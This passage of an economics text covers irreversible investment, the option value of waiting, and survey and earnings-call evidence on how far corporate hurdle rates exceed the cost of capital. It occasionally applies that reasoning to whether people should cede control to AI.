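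Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified an earlier model with a lag between investment and completion so that it could be solved exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty discourages investment. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, a working paper on the same model, reports that with a long enough lag, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Delaney notes that few models of irreversible investment include such lags, so the usual link between volatility and the multiple is least certain for slow projects.

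Splitting a project into stages can reduce the required multiple much more. In the models so far, the firm learns by waiting, but some information comes only from starting, such as what a prototype costs to build or whether a drug has side effects. Pindyck gives a version of the widget factory that costs $1,200 and can be built only this year. Building it without research would lose $100 on average. For $50, the firm can first find out which way the price will move. It then builds only if the price will rise, which happens half of the time and gains $400. The plan is therefore worth $150 on average after paying for the research.

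The firm should therefore begin a project worth less than its total cost, since it can stop after spending $50. A small trial of AI decision-making could be justified in the same way, provided people really could end it.

### Risk that a firm cannot hedge

Henderson's finding that unhedged risk lowers the threshold depends on the investment ending the risk. In the original widget factory example, suppose the firm can sell the finished factory at once for its market value of $1,100. Building then brings a guaranteed $300, while waiting brings an even chance of $773 in today's money or nothing. Waiting is worth more on average, but a cautious firm might well take the $300.

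If the firm has to keep the factory, however, risk aversion gives it more reason to wait. Building now means an even chance of gaining $800 or losing $200, while waiting has a higher average payoff and no chance of a loss. Ceding control to AI resembles keeping the factory, since people would have to live with the results.

In Henderson's model, the threshold falls further the less closely the hedging asset follows the project. Even an asset highly correlated with the project can be a poor substitute for a perfect hedge. In some cases where the standard model implies that the firm should wait forever, a small amount of unhedged risk is enough to produce a finite threshold.

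### Unknown probabilities

A firm faces ambiguity when it cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. The firm that Gierens and Neumann study has a milder problem. It starts with a single set of beliefs and only has to revise them as it waits and infers the growth rate of profits.

In 2007, Nishimura and Ozaki modelled a more cautious firm, which considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each choice by the least favourable ones. Suppose its discount rate is 4% and its best guess is that cash flows will not grow, but it considers any growth rate from −2% to 2% possible. It then plans for −2%, which raises δ from 4% to 6%.

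Ambiguity raises the yearly cash flow needed to justify investing in a $100 project from $8 to $9.46. A project with that cash flow is worth $237 if growth is zero, the firm's best guess, and $158 if growth is −2%, its worst case. The required multiple therefore rises from 2 to 2.37 if the analyst uses the best guess, but falls to 1.58 if the analyst uses the worst case. Anyone who estimates the benefits of AI pessimistically and also requires them to be twice the cost is counting some of the same caution twice.

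### What a wrong threshold costs

With so many influences on the multiple, a firm will rarely know the right one. How much this matters varies from project to project, as McDonald's calculations show. The table gives the share of the option's value that a firm keeps, for projects that just break even today, with an interest rate of 8%, no growth and a volatility of 30%:

| Discount rate | Best multiple | Range that keeps 90% of the value | Range that keeps 75% | Range that keeps 50% |
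|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.96 | 1.91 to 5.52 | 1.56 to 9.29 | 1.28 to 23.71 |
| 12% | 1.63 | 1.35 to 2.12 | 1.23 to 2.63 | 1.12 to 3.81 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 1.19 to 1.53 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.07 to 2.09 |

In every row, the ranges extend further above the best multiple than below it, so waiting too long again usually loses less value than investing too early. At a discount rate of 12%, a firm keeps 94% of the value if it always waits until a project is worth twice its cost, but 66% if it waits until the project is worth three times its cost.

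The ranges are also wider when the option is more valuable. McDonald proves that this holds generally in the model, so the multiple can be less precise when waiting is more valuable. McDonald also tested a fixed multiple of 1.5 on projects with discount rates from 8% to 16% and growth from −3% to 3%. At a volatility of 30%, this rule kept 71% to almost 100% of the value.

A threat of preemption lowers the required multiple. If the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is 20%, the best multiple in the base case is 1.33, and a firm that holds out for 2 keeps only 59% of the value. At the same risk, McDonald's fixed multiple of 1.5 kept as little as 20% in the worst case, which combined a high discount rate with low volatility.

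All these results assume that the value V of a project never falls below zero, even if the project fails, so a firm that commits too soon can lose at most the cost I. The model therefore cannot represent a factory that poisons a river, or a handover to AI that does more damage than anyone counted in its cost.

Adding such damage to the widget factory example can leave no multiple high enough to justify building now. Suppose that if the price falls, a factory already built causes $770 of harm, which the firm must pay for next year. The expected harm has a present value of $350, so building now is worth $750 before construction costs. A firm that waits can avoid the harm by not building if the price falls, so the right to build for free next year is also worth $750 today. The firm therefore gains nothing by building now even if construction is free, and it should wait if construction costs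 anything.

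## Surveys and earnings calls: how far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

The multiples in the last two sections come from formulas. To learn what firms actually demand, economists have asked finance chiefs for their hurdle rates or looked for them in what managers tell investors. Both methods show that hurdle rates are, on average, above the cost of capital. Estimates of the average gap range from about three percentage points to more than seven, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure the two rates.

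### Surveys from the 1980s and 1990s

In September 1985, the economist Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief financial officers of the 200 largest companies in the Fortune 500. He mainly wanted to learn how firms value future tax deductions, but he also asked what hurdle rate they applied to the after-tax cash from a typical project. He analysed the 95 usable replies in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances* (Summers, 1987).

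The median rate was 15% and the mean was 17%. Almost half of the firms used a rate between 13% and 15%, while 23% used 19% or more, and rates ranged from 8% to 30%. These rates include inflation, which Summers assumed to be 5%, so a 15% hurdle rate is about 10% after inflation.

Summers did not ask firms for their cost of capital, so the survey does not show how far their hurdle rates exceeded it. It did show that hurdle rates varied between firms far more than standard estimates of the cost of capital did. Summers also doubted that managers who report an unsuitable rate make the right choices anyway, because competition puts little pressure on firms to correct this kind of mistake. McDonald later suggested, more optimistically, that managers copy whatever hurdle rates seem to work.

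James Poterba and Summers published a larger survey in 1995, based on answers from chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies around 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% in real terms. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, convert this to 17.8% in nominal terms, using the 5% inflation expected at the time (1.122 × 1.05 = 1.178). Poterba and Summers thought these rates exceeded both what the firms paid lenders and what their shareholders required. If so, the rates also exceeded the cost of capital, which is an average of the two.

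### The 2003 survey of 127 companies

Measuring how far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital requires both figures for the same firms. For *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*, Meier and Tarhan sent a questionnaire to 4,600 finance chiefs of US companies in autumn 2003. Only 127 completed it (under 3%), but most identified their firms, so the researchers could calculate a cost of capital for many of them from market data. The questions avoided the term "cost of capital" because survey respondents tend to give the answers they think the researcher expects.

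Meier and Tarhan found a mean hurdle rate of 14.1% among the 101 firms with usable survey answers. For the 70 firms they could match with market data, the mean was about five points above the calculated cost of capital. Using the same survey, Jagannathan and colleagues (2011) report a mean hurdle rate of 14.8% and a cost of capital about half that, a gap of more than seven points.

The difference probably has a lot to do with assumptions about the return that shareholders require, which no one can observe directly. Meier and Tarhan assumed that investors demand 6.6 points more from shares than from government bonds, a deliberately high figure chosen to avoid exaggerating the wedge. The 2011 paper arrives at 3.8 points. With government bonds paying 4.3%, a debt-free company of average risk has a cost of capital of 10.9% on the first assumption and 8.1% on the second, so the same hurdle rate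 gives wedges almost three points apart.

Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, also found that hurdle rates average twice the cost of capital. Their data almost certainly come from the 2003 survey, so this is not independent confirmation. Meier and Tarhan co-wrote the article, and a CFA Institute summary (2017) gives its sample as 127 firms.

When Meier and Tarhan asked firms what their hurdle rate represented, 72% of those that answered said it was their cost of capital, which would mean there was no gap between the two. Some may have been adding a margin without admitting it, but others may have believed that their capital cost more than the researchers calculated.

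### Asking firms for both rates

Comparing a firm's hurdle rate with its own estimate of its cost of capital avoids this problem. In 2017, Duke University and the magazine *CFO* asked 306 finance executives for both rates. According to *CFOs Still Spurning Value-Creating Projects* (2017), the mean hurdle rate was 13.6% and the mean cost of capital 10.6%, a gap of three percentage points. The medians were 12% and 9.8%. John Graham, a finance professor at Duke, said that firms with such a gap pass up projects that would create value.

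Graham revisited hurdle rates in a 2022 address published in the *Journal of Finance*. According to Gormsen and Huber, he found that about 80% of large firms use a hurdle rate and that the average rate was again close to those in earlier surveys.

A typical firm may set its hurdle rate at its cost of capital even when the average gap between the two is three points. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 295 practitioners for its 2026 report on the cost of capital. AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports that 62% of organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate, and 38% set a higher one. If the same split held among firms with an average gap of three points, the 38% would be adding an average of about eight points.

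A firm can be cautious in its forecasts as well as in its hurdle rate, so the wedge between that rate and the cost of capital can miss some of its caution. In the AFP survey, 63% of respondents examine pessimistic scenarios and 52% build financial cushions into their forecasts. A firm that lowers its cash-flow forecasts by a fifth and then discounts them at its cost of capital has no wedge, but it rejects many projects with a positive expected value.

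### What managers tell investors

Surveys also rarely follow the same firms for long. Gormsen and Huber got around this by reading transcripts of conference calls, which most listed companies hold every quarter.

They downloaded about 400,000 transcripts from January 2002 to September 2021. A computer search picked out paragraphs that mentioned a percentage along with a term such as "hurdle rate", "cost of capital" or "fudge factor". At least two research assistants read each of the resulting 74,000 paragraphs, which took two and a half years.

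They recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager stated it as a requirement. In early 2014, for example, managers at the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and its hurdle rate at 15%, which went into the data as 9.25% and 15%. Earlier in the call, the managers had said Intuit was investing in opportunities that yielded more than 15%. That remark alone would not have counted, because a firm can expect 15% from its projects without requiring it.

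The results were:

| | Mean | Middle 90% of observations | Observations | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle rate | 15.7% | 8% to 27.5% | 2,728 | 1,284 |
| Perceived cost of capital | 8.4% | 4% to 12.8% | 2,673 | 1,303 |

Managers have reasons to be accurate on these calls. Analysts can compare a stated hurdle rate with the firm's later investments, and lawyers use the transcripts as evidence in shareholder lawsuits. Gormsen and Huber also found evidence that the stated rates guide firms' decisions. When a firm raises its hurdle rate by one percentage point, its net investment over the next year is lower by about 0.8% of its capital stock. In 211 cases where managers also gave the return on a completed project, a hurdle rate one point higher was associated with a return about 1.3 points higher.

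The sample consists mainly of large companies and includes half of the 100 largest listed firms. It covers 20 countries, but about 60% of the observations are from the United States. The sampled firms are close to other listed firms in profitability and risk of bankruptcy. But only about 1% of earnings calls contain a usable hurdle rate. Gormsen and Huber see no clear reason why firms that state one should differ from the rest. Still, a manager who wants to appear careful with shareholders' money may be more likely to mention a high rate than a low one.

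### Correcting for overhead costs

In the raw averages, hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital by 7.3 percentage points, but more than half of that gap seems to come from how firms account for overhead, such as the cost of running a head office.

Suppose a shop costs $100,000 to open and is expected to bring in $15,700 a year. Head office will spend $4,200 a year on planning, administration and marketing for it. A retailer that leaves out these head-office costs calculates a return of 15.7%, while one that includes them calculates 11.5%. If the first requires 15.7% and the second 11.5%, they are equally demanding and will make the same decision about the shop.

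Textbooks recommend including all costs in the forecast. To see how much difference this makes, Gormsen and Huber searched the full transcripts for hurdle rates where they could be certain that the forecasts included all overhead. These were 15% of the recorded hurdle rates and averaged 11.5%. The corrected wedge over the perceived cost of capital, 8.4%, is therefore 3.1 percentage points.

The corrected figure of 11.5% also fits better with what firms earn than 15.7% does. US listed companies earned an average of 13.5% on their invested capital over the period, and a firm's lowest acceptable return should normally be below the average return on its projects.

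The correction compares different firms, though, so it would remove too much if the firms that include all overhead also tend to be in safer industries, where hurdle rates would be lower anyway. The gap between the two groups stayed at around four to five points throughout the period, so it is not the result of a few unusual years, but it could still reflect lasting differences between the firms.

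Overhead may explain much of the wedge in the older surveys too. Most of the rates that Poterba and Summers collected applied to single divisions and excluded overhead. Gormsen and Huber roughly estimate that the corrected US wedge rose by 2.3 points from 1990 to 2003, reaching 3.2 points. That would put the 1990 wedge at about one point, even though the average hurdle rate that year was almost 18%.

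Subtracting the same 4.2 points from the mean hurdle rate in the 2017 Duke survey gives 9.4%, which is below the 10.6% cost of capital that the executives surveyed reported. They may have included more overhead in their forecasts than the firms on conference calls did. Or many of them may have had no real wedge between their hurdle rate and their cost of capital, as most respondents to the 2026 AFP survey say of their own organisations.

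### Why the wedge grew

Average hurdle rates have stayed fairly stable even though the cost of capital has fallen. Gormsen and Huber tracked the US wedge between the two by comparing each firm with itself over time, so that changes in the mix of firms would not distort the trend. They found that the wedge grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. In an October 2025 summary of their research, they say it rose from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

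Much of the growth happened because firms rarely revise their hurdle rates:

| Time between two observations of a firm | Share of firms with a different hurdle rate | Change in hurdle rate for each one-point change in the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 17% | about 0 |
| 3 to 4 years | 33% | 0.25 points |
| 12 years or more | about 75% | about 0.6 points |

The last figure is too uncertain to rule out a full one-point change, so hurdle rates may eventually move one-for-one with the cost of capital.

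Firms know that their cost of capital has changed, and around 70% report a different figure within two years, but many leave their hurdle rates alone. In 2015, the finance chief of Ball Corporation, a packaging company, told analysts that its hurdle rate had been 9% "for a long time", although its cost of capital was now below 6%. More than half of the companies that answered Meier and Tarhan's survey had not changed their hurdle rate in the previous three years, and 41% of the US firms in Graham's survey had not changed theirs by a full percentage point in ten years.

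Gormsen and Huber simulated firms that revised their hurdle rates as slowly as real firms do. This delay alone produced over half of the increase in the wedge. If the cost of capital stayed at its 2021 level, the wedge would take up to 20 years to return to its 2002 level.

This complicates using the wedge as a measure of caution about irreversible choices. Ball's 9% hurdle rate is 1.5 times its 6% cost of capital. If the cost of capital had been 8% when the company chose that rate, the ratio would have been only 1.13. The company would look much more cautious in 2015 even though it hadn't decided to be.

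Fukui, Gormsen and Huber extend the conference-call data to 2024 in *Sticky Discount Rates*. In the early 2020s, expected inflation rose and firms reported higher funding costs, but hurdle rates barely changed. The wedge has therefore probably shrunk from its peak, again without firms deciding to become bolder. Over the whole period, about 15% of firms changed their hurdle rate within a year and a half, and 40% within five years.

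By October 2025 the dataset had grown to 7,000 observations of the two rates from 3,000 firms, and Gormsen and Huber still put the average wedge at three percentage points. The 2026 AFP survey suggests that hurdle rates are more flexible, with 51% of organisations saying they adjust them when market conditions change. The two findings are compatible if firms adjust only after large or lasting changes. One finance leader told AFP that any adjustment outside the annual review would be exceptional.

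### Turning wedges into multiples

We can convert these wedges into multiples by taking a project that just meets the firm's hurdle rate and calculating its value at the firm's cost of capital.

Take a project that costs $100 and pays the same amount every year forever. At a hurdle rate of 15.7%, it must pay $15.70 a year. At the cost of capital, which is 8.43% before rounding, that income is worth:

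15.70/0.0843 = $186, a multiple of 1.86

11.50/0.0843 = $136, a multiple of 1.36 after the overhead correction

For a perpetual level income, the multiple is therefore just the hurdle rate divided by the cost of capital.

For an income that stops after ten years, the value today of $1 a year at a yearly rate x is:

(1 − (1 + x)⁻¹⁰)/x

This comes to $6.58 at 8.43%, $4.89 at 15.7%, and $5.77 at 11.5%. A project that costs $100 must pay 100/4.89, or about $20.50 a year, to meet the 15.7% hurdle. At the cost of capital, that income is worth about $135. The two multiples are:

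6.58/4.89 = 1.35

6.58/5.77 = 1.14 after the overhead correction

The same method gives these multiples for other lengths of time:

| Level yearly income for | Raw hurdle rate, 15.7% | After overhead correction, 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 7 years | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| 10 years | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| 20 years | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Forever | 1.86 | 1.36 |

The corrected column is the better guide. If a firm requires 15.7% because its forecast leaves out head-office costs, it is asking for less than $186 of value for every $100 it spends, since part of the $186 will pay for the head office.

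Meier and Tarhan found that a typical project lasted 6.7 years. For such a project, a hurdle rate three points above the cost of capital means requiring a value only about a tenth above the cost. The bottom row is the closest match for a choice with permanent effects, such as ceding control to AI. Its corrected multiple of 1.36 is still well below the factor of two that McDonald and Siegel made famous.

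Other assumptions can raise it. If the perpetual income grows by 2% a year, perhaps because prices rise with inflation, McDonald's formula for hurdle rates gives:

(11.5 − 2)/(8.43 − 2) = 1.48

The choice of cost of capital matters even more. All of these figures use the firms' own estimate of 8.43%, but in one calculation Gormsen and Huber put the average cost of capital in financial markets at only 5.5%. Dividing the 11.5% hurdle rate by 5.5% gives a perpetual multiple of 2.09, close to the theoretical factor of two. But much of that excess would be unintentional, because managers who believe their capital costs 8.43% think they are asking for a premium of 36%, not 109%. The firms' own estimate is therefore more relevant for judging how much caution they choose.

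The surveys give a similar spread of results:

| Source | Mean hurdle rate | Cost of capital | Perpetual multiple | Ten-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and Tarhan | 14.1% | about 9.1%, calculated by the researchers | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Jagannathan and colleagues | 14.8% | about 7.4%, calculated by the researchers | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| *CFOs Still Spurning Value-Creating Projects* | 13.6% | 10.6%, reported by firms | 1.28 | 1.13 |
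| Gormsen and Huber, raw | 15.7% | 8.43%, reported by firms | 1.86 | 1.35 |
| Gormsen and Huber, corrected | 11.5% | 8.43%, reported by firms | 1.36 | 1.14 |

The first two rows describe the same 2003 survey. Only the last row includes an overhead correction. The table isn't reliable evidence of a trend because, as Fukui and colleagues warn, different surveys ask about different types of hurdle rate and reach different kinds of firms.

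The two conference-call averages also come from overlapping but different sets of firms. The data contain only 257 cases in which a firm stated both rates in the same quarter. If the firms that mention their hurdle rates are riskier than those that mention their cost of capital, the wedge and the multiple are both too high.

Dividing one average by another can also misrepresent individual firms. Suppose two firms both have a hurdle rate of 12%, but one has a cost of capital of 6% and the other 12%. Their perpetual multiples are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, but dividing the average hurdle rate by the average cost of capital gives 1.33. A multiple of 1.36 therefore summarizes the group, and few firms may apply anything close to it.

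### One rate for many kinds of project

None of these sources separately reports the return firms require from irreversible projects. Most firms on the conference calls quote a single hurdle rate, and where a firm has several, Gormsen and Huber record the one that covers most of its business. In Meier and Tarhan's survey, 54% of companies with several divisions always used one company-wide rate. A firm may therefore apply the same rate to delivery trucks and to a steel plant, which is a far less reversible investment.

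A single hurdle rate could hide a large irreversibility premium. For example, a firm with a 9% cost of capital might need to require 9% from reversible projects and 17% from irreversible ones. If it uses 13% for everything, its perpetual multiple is 1.44, but the right multiple for its irreversible projects is 1.89. But the 13% might also have nothing to do with irreversibility.

Some firms vary their hurdle rates, but not by how easily they could reverse a project. In the 2026 AFP survey, 48% of organisations adjust the rate for new business initiatives or large investments. Many large investments are hard to reverse, but a company that buys another can often sell it again. Meier and Tarhan found that 29% of firms use a lower hurdle rate for strategic projects, which firms value partly for the further projects that may follow. A first factory in a foreign country could be such a project,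 and the firm might recover little of its cost if it failed. These firms may therefore use lower hurdle rates for some of their least reversible investments.

A hurdle rate also doesn't show what happens to the projects that fail to meet it. One firm may reject a factory with an expected return of 10%, watch the market for two years, and build it once the expected return reaches 14%. Another may reject the same factory and never consider it again. Both would report the same hurdle rate, but only the first has used the option to wait.

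## Statistical evidence: how much of the gap reflects the value of waiting

A hurdle rate three points above the cost of capital is a sign of caution, but we can't tell from the gap alone what the firm is cautious about. If the gap is a premium for irreversibility, it should be larger where waiting is worth more, and several studies find this pattern. But almost everything that makes waiting valuable could also raise hurdle rates for other reasons, and some of the same researchers have given two different explanations for results that appear to come from a single survey.

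### Two explanations of one survey

In 2011, Jagannathan and colleagues argued that the wedge reflects the option to defer investment. They started from McDonald and Siegel's theory but considered a different reason to wait. The owner of the widget factory waits to learn whether the factory will be profitable, whereas their firm turns down a good project because a better one may come along and the firm cannot do both. They compare the firm's problem to that of an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next.

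They tested this on the 73 firms from the 2003 survey that they could match with market data. Their model treats each hurdle rate as the firm's cost of capital plus a premium that depends on five characteristics. Three of these had a clear effect:

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on the hurdle rate | Why waiting might be worth more | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, as a share of the firm's market value | 1.2 points higher for each extra 10% | The firm is saving for better projects | The firm fears it could not raise money later |
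| Share of stock returns in the industry that the overall market explains | 3.7 points lower for each extra 10% | Where this share is low, future projects vary more | Managers dislike risks specific to their firm |
| Sales growth per employee, on a ten-step scale | 0.8 points higher for each step | Fast-growing firms have more to lose by tying up staff | The firm has too few staff for its current projects |

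The industry's past stock returns and the firm's financial health had no clear effect in the main model. Together, the five characteristics explained about 35% of the variation in hurdle rates between firms, while the cost of capital explained about 10%.

The 35% describes variation between firms, so it doesn't measure how much of the wedge is an irreversibility premium. If every firm added exactly five points because its projects were irreversible, that premium would account for the whole wedge but explain none of the variation. Conversely, if some firms added to their hurdle rates and others subtracted, the premium could average close to zero but explain much of the variation.

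Five years later, with David Matsa as a co-author, Jagannathan and colleagues put more weight on shortages of managers and staff in explaining the gap. Both papers almost certainly use the 2003 survey. Their mean hurdle rates, 14.8% and 15.1%, probably differ because the researchers cleaned the data differently, so the shift in emphasis reflects a change in how they interpreted the survey.

Love (2017), in *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, reports the later argument from interviews with Jagannathan and Matsa. Firms that said they were short of organisational capacity added more to their cost of capital than others. A new factory needs supervision as well as money, and a talented employee running one project is unavailable for the next. Firms with plenty of cash and little debt also added more, while firms short of finance added less. Jagannathan's explanation is that cash-rich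 firms are often growing firms that can wait for the best projects.

### Is a shortage of staff a reason to keep options open?

A company can be right to turn down a profitable project. Suppose it has one team able to run a large project. Project A would gain $10 million and occupy the team for three years. There is an even chance that next year will bring project B, which would gain $30 million in today's money. If the company starts A, it cannot do B. Waiting is worth $15 million on average, which is more than A would gain, so the company should turn A down. A high hurdle rate is one way to make sure that it does.

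Waiting has option value in this example only if the team cannot leave A and nobody knows whether B will arrive. If the team could switch to B without loss, the company would start A immediately. If B were certain to arrive, the company would still turn A down, but only because B is better, and it would learn nothing by waiting. A shortage of staff therefore creates an option value when assignments are hard to reverse and future projects are uncertain, and is ordinary rationing otherwise.

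Even when the option value is real, it comes from keeping managers free and has little to do with whether A is reversible. If the company hired a second team, it would no longer have this reason to turn A down, although A's factory would be just as hard to sell. The main thing to learn by waiting to cede control to AI is whether the handover would go well. A wedge caused by a shortage of managers is very weak evidence of how much that information is worth.

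Shortages also stop projects that clear the hurdle rate. *CFOs Still Spurning Value-Creating Projects* reports that in the 2017 Duke survey, only 21% of finance executives said their company pursues every project expected to beat its hurdle rate, and 67% said it does not. Asked what held them back, 51% cited a shortage of management time and expertise, 41% a poor fit with the company's core strategy, 39% too much risk, almost 38% a shortage of funding and 32% a shortage of employees. If hurdle rates fully reflected the shortage of managers, companies would not need to turn down so many projects that clear them.

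### Firm-specific risk

In textbook finance, a firm's cost of capital should include a reward only for risks that investors cannot diversify away, such as a recession. Shareholders can diversify away a risk that affects only one firm by spreading their money over many. If two companies bid for the same defence contract, an investor who owns both hardly cares which one wins.

Yet hurdle rates are higher at firms with more firm-specific risk. Gormsen and Huber find this using the share-price volatility implied by option prices. They cite the same result in Paul Décaire's *Capital Budgeting and Idiosyncratic Risk* (2024), and Jagannathan and colleagues found it in the 2003 survey.

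The theory of waiting predicts this. In the option formula, σ includes every source of uncertainty about a project's value, because a firm that waits can avoid a loss from any of them. But there are other possible reasons. Gormsen and Huber suggest that a firm's new projects may be riskier than its old ones, that its shares may be mispriced, or that some of its owners may have too much of their wealth in the firm. Matsa and Jagannathan add that managers may be protecting their careers, since a failure specific to one company is harder to blame on the economy.

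### A direct test of irreversibility

Gormsen and Huber separated the value of waiting from these other reasons by looking at how easily each firm could resell its assets. If firms raise hurdle rates in uncertain times because they cannot undo their investments, the rise should be larger at firms whose assets few others could use. A dislike of risk alone would not obviously produce this difference.

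The study measured irreversibility with an index by Hyunseob Kim and Howard Kung, which scores how widely other firms could use a firm's assets. It then related 872 observations of hurdle rates to implied volatility, irreversibility, and their interaction (the two multiplied together). The interaction shows whether hurdle rates are more strongly related to volatility at firms whose assets are harder to resell. The regressions compare each firm with itself over time.

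| Outcome | Interaction of volatility and irreversibility | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle rate | 18.1 | 10.6 | −2.7 to 38.9 |
| Wedge over the perceived cost of capital | 24.2 | 10.9 | 2.8 to 45.6 |
| Wedge over the estimated cost in financial markets | 27.8 | 11.7 | 4.9 to 50.7 |

The figure of 24.2 means that when volatility rises by ten percentage points, the wedge rises by about 0.24 points more at a firm that scores 0.1 higher on the irreversibility index. Given the interval, the true difference could be almost zero or nearly twice as large.

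The result for the hurdle rate itself is weaker. The estimated effect is 18.1, compared with 24.2 for the wedge, and its interval includes zero. The difference must come from the cost of capital, so about a quarter of the estimated effect on the wedge reflects a lower predicted cost of capital at these firms, and only three-quarters reflects managers requiring higher returns.

This is still the best statistical evidence that irreversibility affects hurdle rates. An earlier study, Driver and Temple (2003) in *Governance, Strategy, and Investment*, similarly reports that risk raised hurdle rates in one of its two groups of firms, with some evidence of an irreversibility effect.

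But the test cannot show how much of the average wedge is an irreversibility premium. Suppose a steelmaker has a wedge of five points and a trucking company has a wedge of two. Volatility rises, and the wedges become 5.5 and 2.2. The test measures only the 0.3-point difference between the two increases. It compares each firm with itself over time, which removes anything constant, including the original five and two points. The result would be the same whether all or none of the steelmaker's original five points were an irreversibility premium.

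The size of the response suggests that firms react less than they should according to the theory. If Gormsen and Huber did not rescale the index, it is zero for a firm whose assets nobody else could use, and their estimates imply that ten extra points of volatility raise such a firm's wedge by about 0.8 points. In McDonald's example with a discount rate of 8%, an increase in volatility from 30% to 40% raises the best hurdle rate by 4.2 points. The comparison is rough, because the volatility of a firm's shares is not the volatility of its projects and the 0.8 estimate is uncertain. Firms also leave their hurdle rates unchanged for years at a time, so we would expect them to respond little to a temporary rise in risk.

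### Limits on finance

A firm that cannot raise enough money for all its good projects has to choose among them. In 2016, the finance chief of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan gave this reason for its 15% hurdle rate, telling analysts that "we have a limited amount of capital".

The evidence on whether this is common is mixed. Gormsen and Huber found larger wedges at firms that score high on an index of financial constraints, while Jagannathan and colleagues found smaller ones at constrained firms. The index depends on a firm's size and age, so it may partly reflect other features of small, young companies.

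Wood (2026), in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, argues that Gormsen and Huber looked for the wrong kind of constraint. Their index identifies firms in or near financial trouble, only about 7% of the total. Wood thinks many healthy, growing firms are also constrained, because lenders and shareholders will supply only a limited amount of money over a planning period.

For example, suppose a firm with $100 million in sales wants to grow by 10%, and each extra dollar of yearly sales requires $1.50 of investment. It needs to invest $15 million. If it can borrow 40% of that, the other $9 million must come from profits. If taxes, interest and dividends take 40% of its profits, it must earn $15 million to keep $9 million. If it earns only $12 million, it keeps $7.2 million and, with borrowing in the same proportion, can invest $12 million in total. It has to drop $3 million of projects, even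 if they would all return more than the cost of capital. Its hurdle rate is the lowest return among the projects it can still fund.

Wood's theory could explain why hurdle rates respond so slowly to interest rates. A firm with a lot of long-term debt keeps paying the old rate until the debt matures, so a fall in interest rates can take years to ease its budget. Under the theory, firms with plenty of cash can also be constrained, because they may need that cash as a cushion against bad years. The theory is therefore hard to refute with data on cash holdings. Wood has not been able to test it on Gormsen and Huber's raw data, which other researchers cannot legally obtain.

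If Wood is right, much of the wedge exists because firms have limited money. A firm with more projects than it could fund would have this wedge whether or not its projects were reversible. Forcing firms to lower their hurdle rates would also do serious damage, since they would commit to more projects than they could pay for.

### Market power and the appearance of discipline

Gormsen and Huber put more weight on managers' beliefs about investors. Investors worry that managers will spend money making the company bigger instead of more profitable, and a strict hurdle rate can reassure them. Gormsen and Huber found 123 calls on which managers explained why their hurdle rate was above their cost of capital or why they had not lowered it. In 59% of them, managers said that a high or stable hurdle rate creates value, and in 33% they cited risk and uncertainty.

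These percentages count the explanations that managers chose to give investors, regardless of the size of the wedge, so they don't show how much of the wedge each explanation accounts for. Wood points out that a finance chief whose firm was short of money would have good reason to talk about discipline instead. A manager who wanted to keep the firm's options open could also truthfully say that a high hurdle rate creates value.

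A high hurdle rate makes a firm turn down some profitable projects, and Gormsen and Huber argue that firms with market power are best able to bear that loss. They find larger wedges at such firms. They also find that between 2002 and 2021, a firm's hurdle rate rose by about 1.8 percentage points relative to other firms' for each additional standard deviation of market power it had at the start of the period. Firms with little market power lowered their hurdle rates as capital became cheaper.

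The theory of waiting could instead explain the larger wedges. A firm with few rivals is less likely to lose a project by delaying, so it can hold out for a higher multiple, as in Novy-Marx's formula. Wood also objects that Gormsen and Huber infer market power from profit margins, but high margins may belong to unusually productive firms that have more good projects than they can finance.

The theory is much worse at explaining why wedges grew. With a volatility of 20% and no expected growth, the best hurdle rate is 13.1% when the interest rate and the cost of capital are both 8%, and 8% when they are both 4%, so the wedge falls from 5.1 points to 4. Cheaper capital should therefore have reduced the irreversibility premium slightly, but actual wedges rose by about 2.5 points. Greater uncertainty after 2010 may have contributed, as Gormsen and Huber suggest, but firms' slowness to revise their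 hurdle rates seems to have mattered more.

None of these explanations accounts for most of the differences between firms. Wood reports that Gormsen and Huber's measures of market power, risk and financial constraints together explain less than a tenth of the variation in the size of wedges.

### A bargaining advantage

In *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, Barry, Carlin and colleagues find that nearly 80% of finance chiefs report a hurdle rate above their cost of capital, and argue that such a rate can help a firm negotiate. Barry's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Corporate Finance and Governance* (2024), which includes the study, quotes an energy company's finance chief as saying that with a higher hurdle rate, "my people go out and get better deals".

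In a simplified version, a firm wants to build a plant that would cost $100 million and earn $15 million a year forever. It also needs a piece of land, which the owner would sell for as little as $5 million. At a 10% cost of capital, the plant is worth $150 million, so the firm could pay up to $50 million for the land. If the two sides split the difference, the price is $27.5 million.

Now suppose head office requires 12% and the manager who negotiates cannot change this. At 12% the plant is worth $125 million, and the manager can offer at most $25 million for the land. Splitting the difference gives a price of $15 million, which saves the firm $12.5 million. But the firm must refuse a plant earning $12 million a year, because at 12% that plant is worth $100 million, which leaves nothing to pay for land. At the true cost of capital, that deal would have gained the firm $7.5 million.

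Barry and his co-authors tested the idea with six surveys of finance chiefs from 2011 to 2022. The wedge averaged just over five percentage points across all firms, and 6.6 points among the 78% that had one. As they expected, wedges were larger at firms with a lower cost of capital and at firms with less bargaining power over their customers and suppliers.

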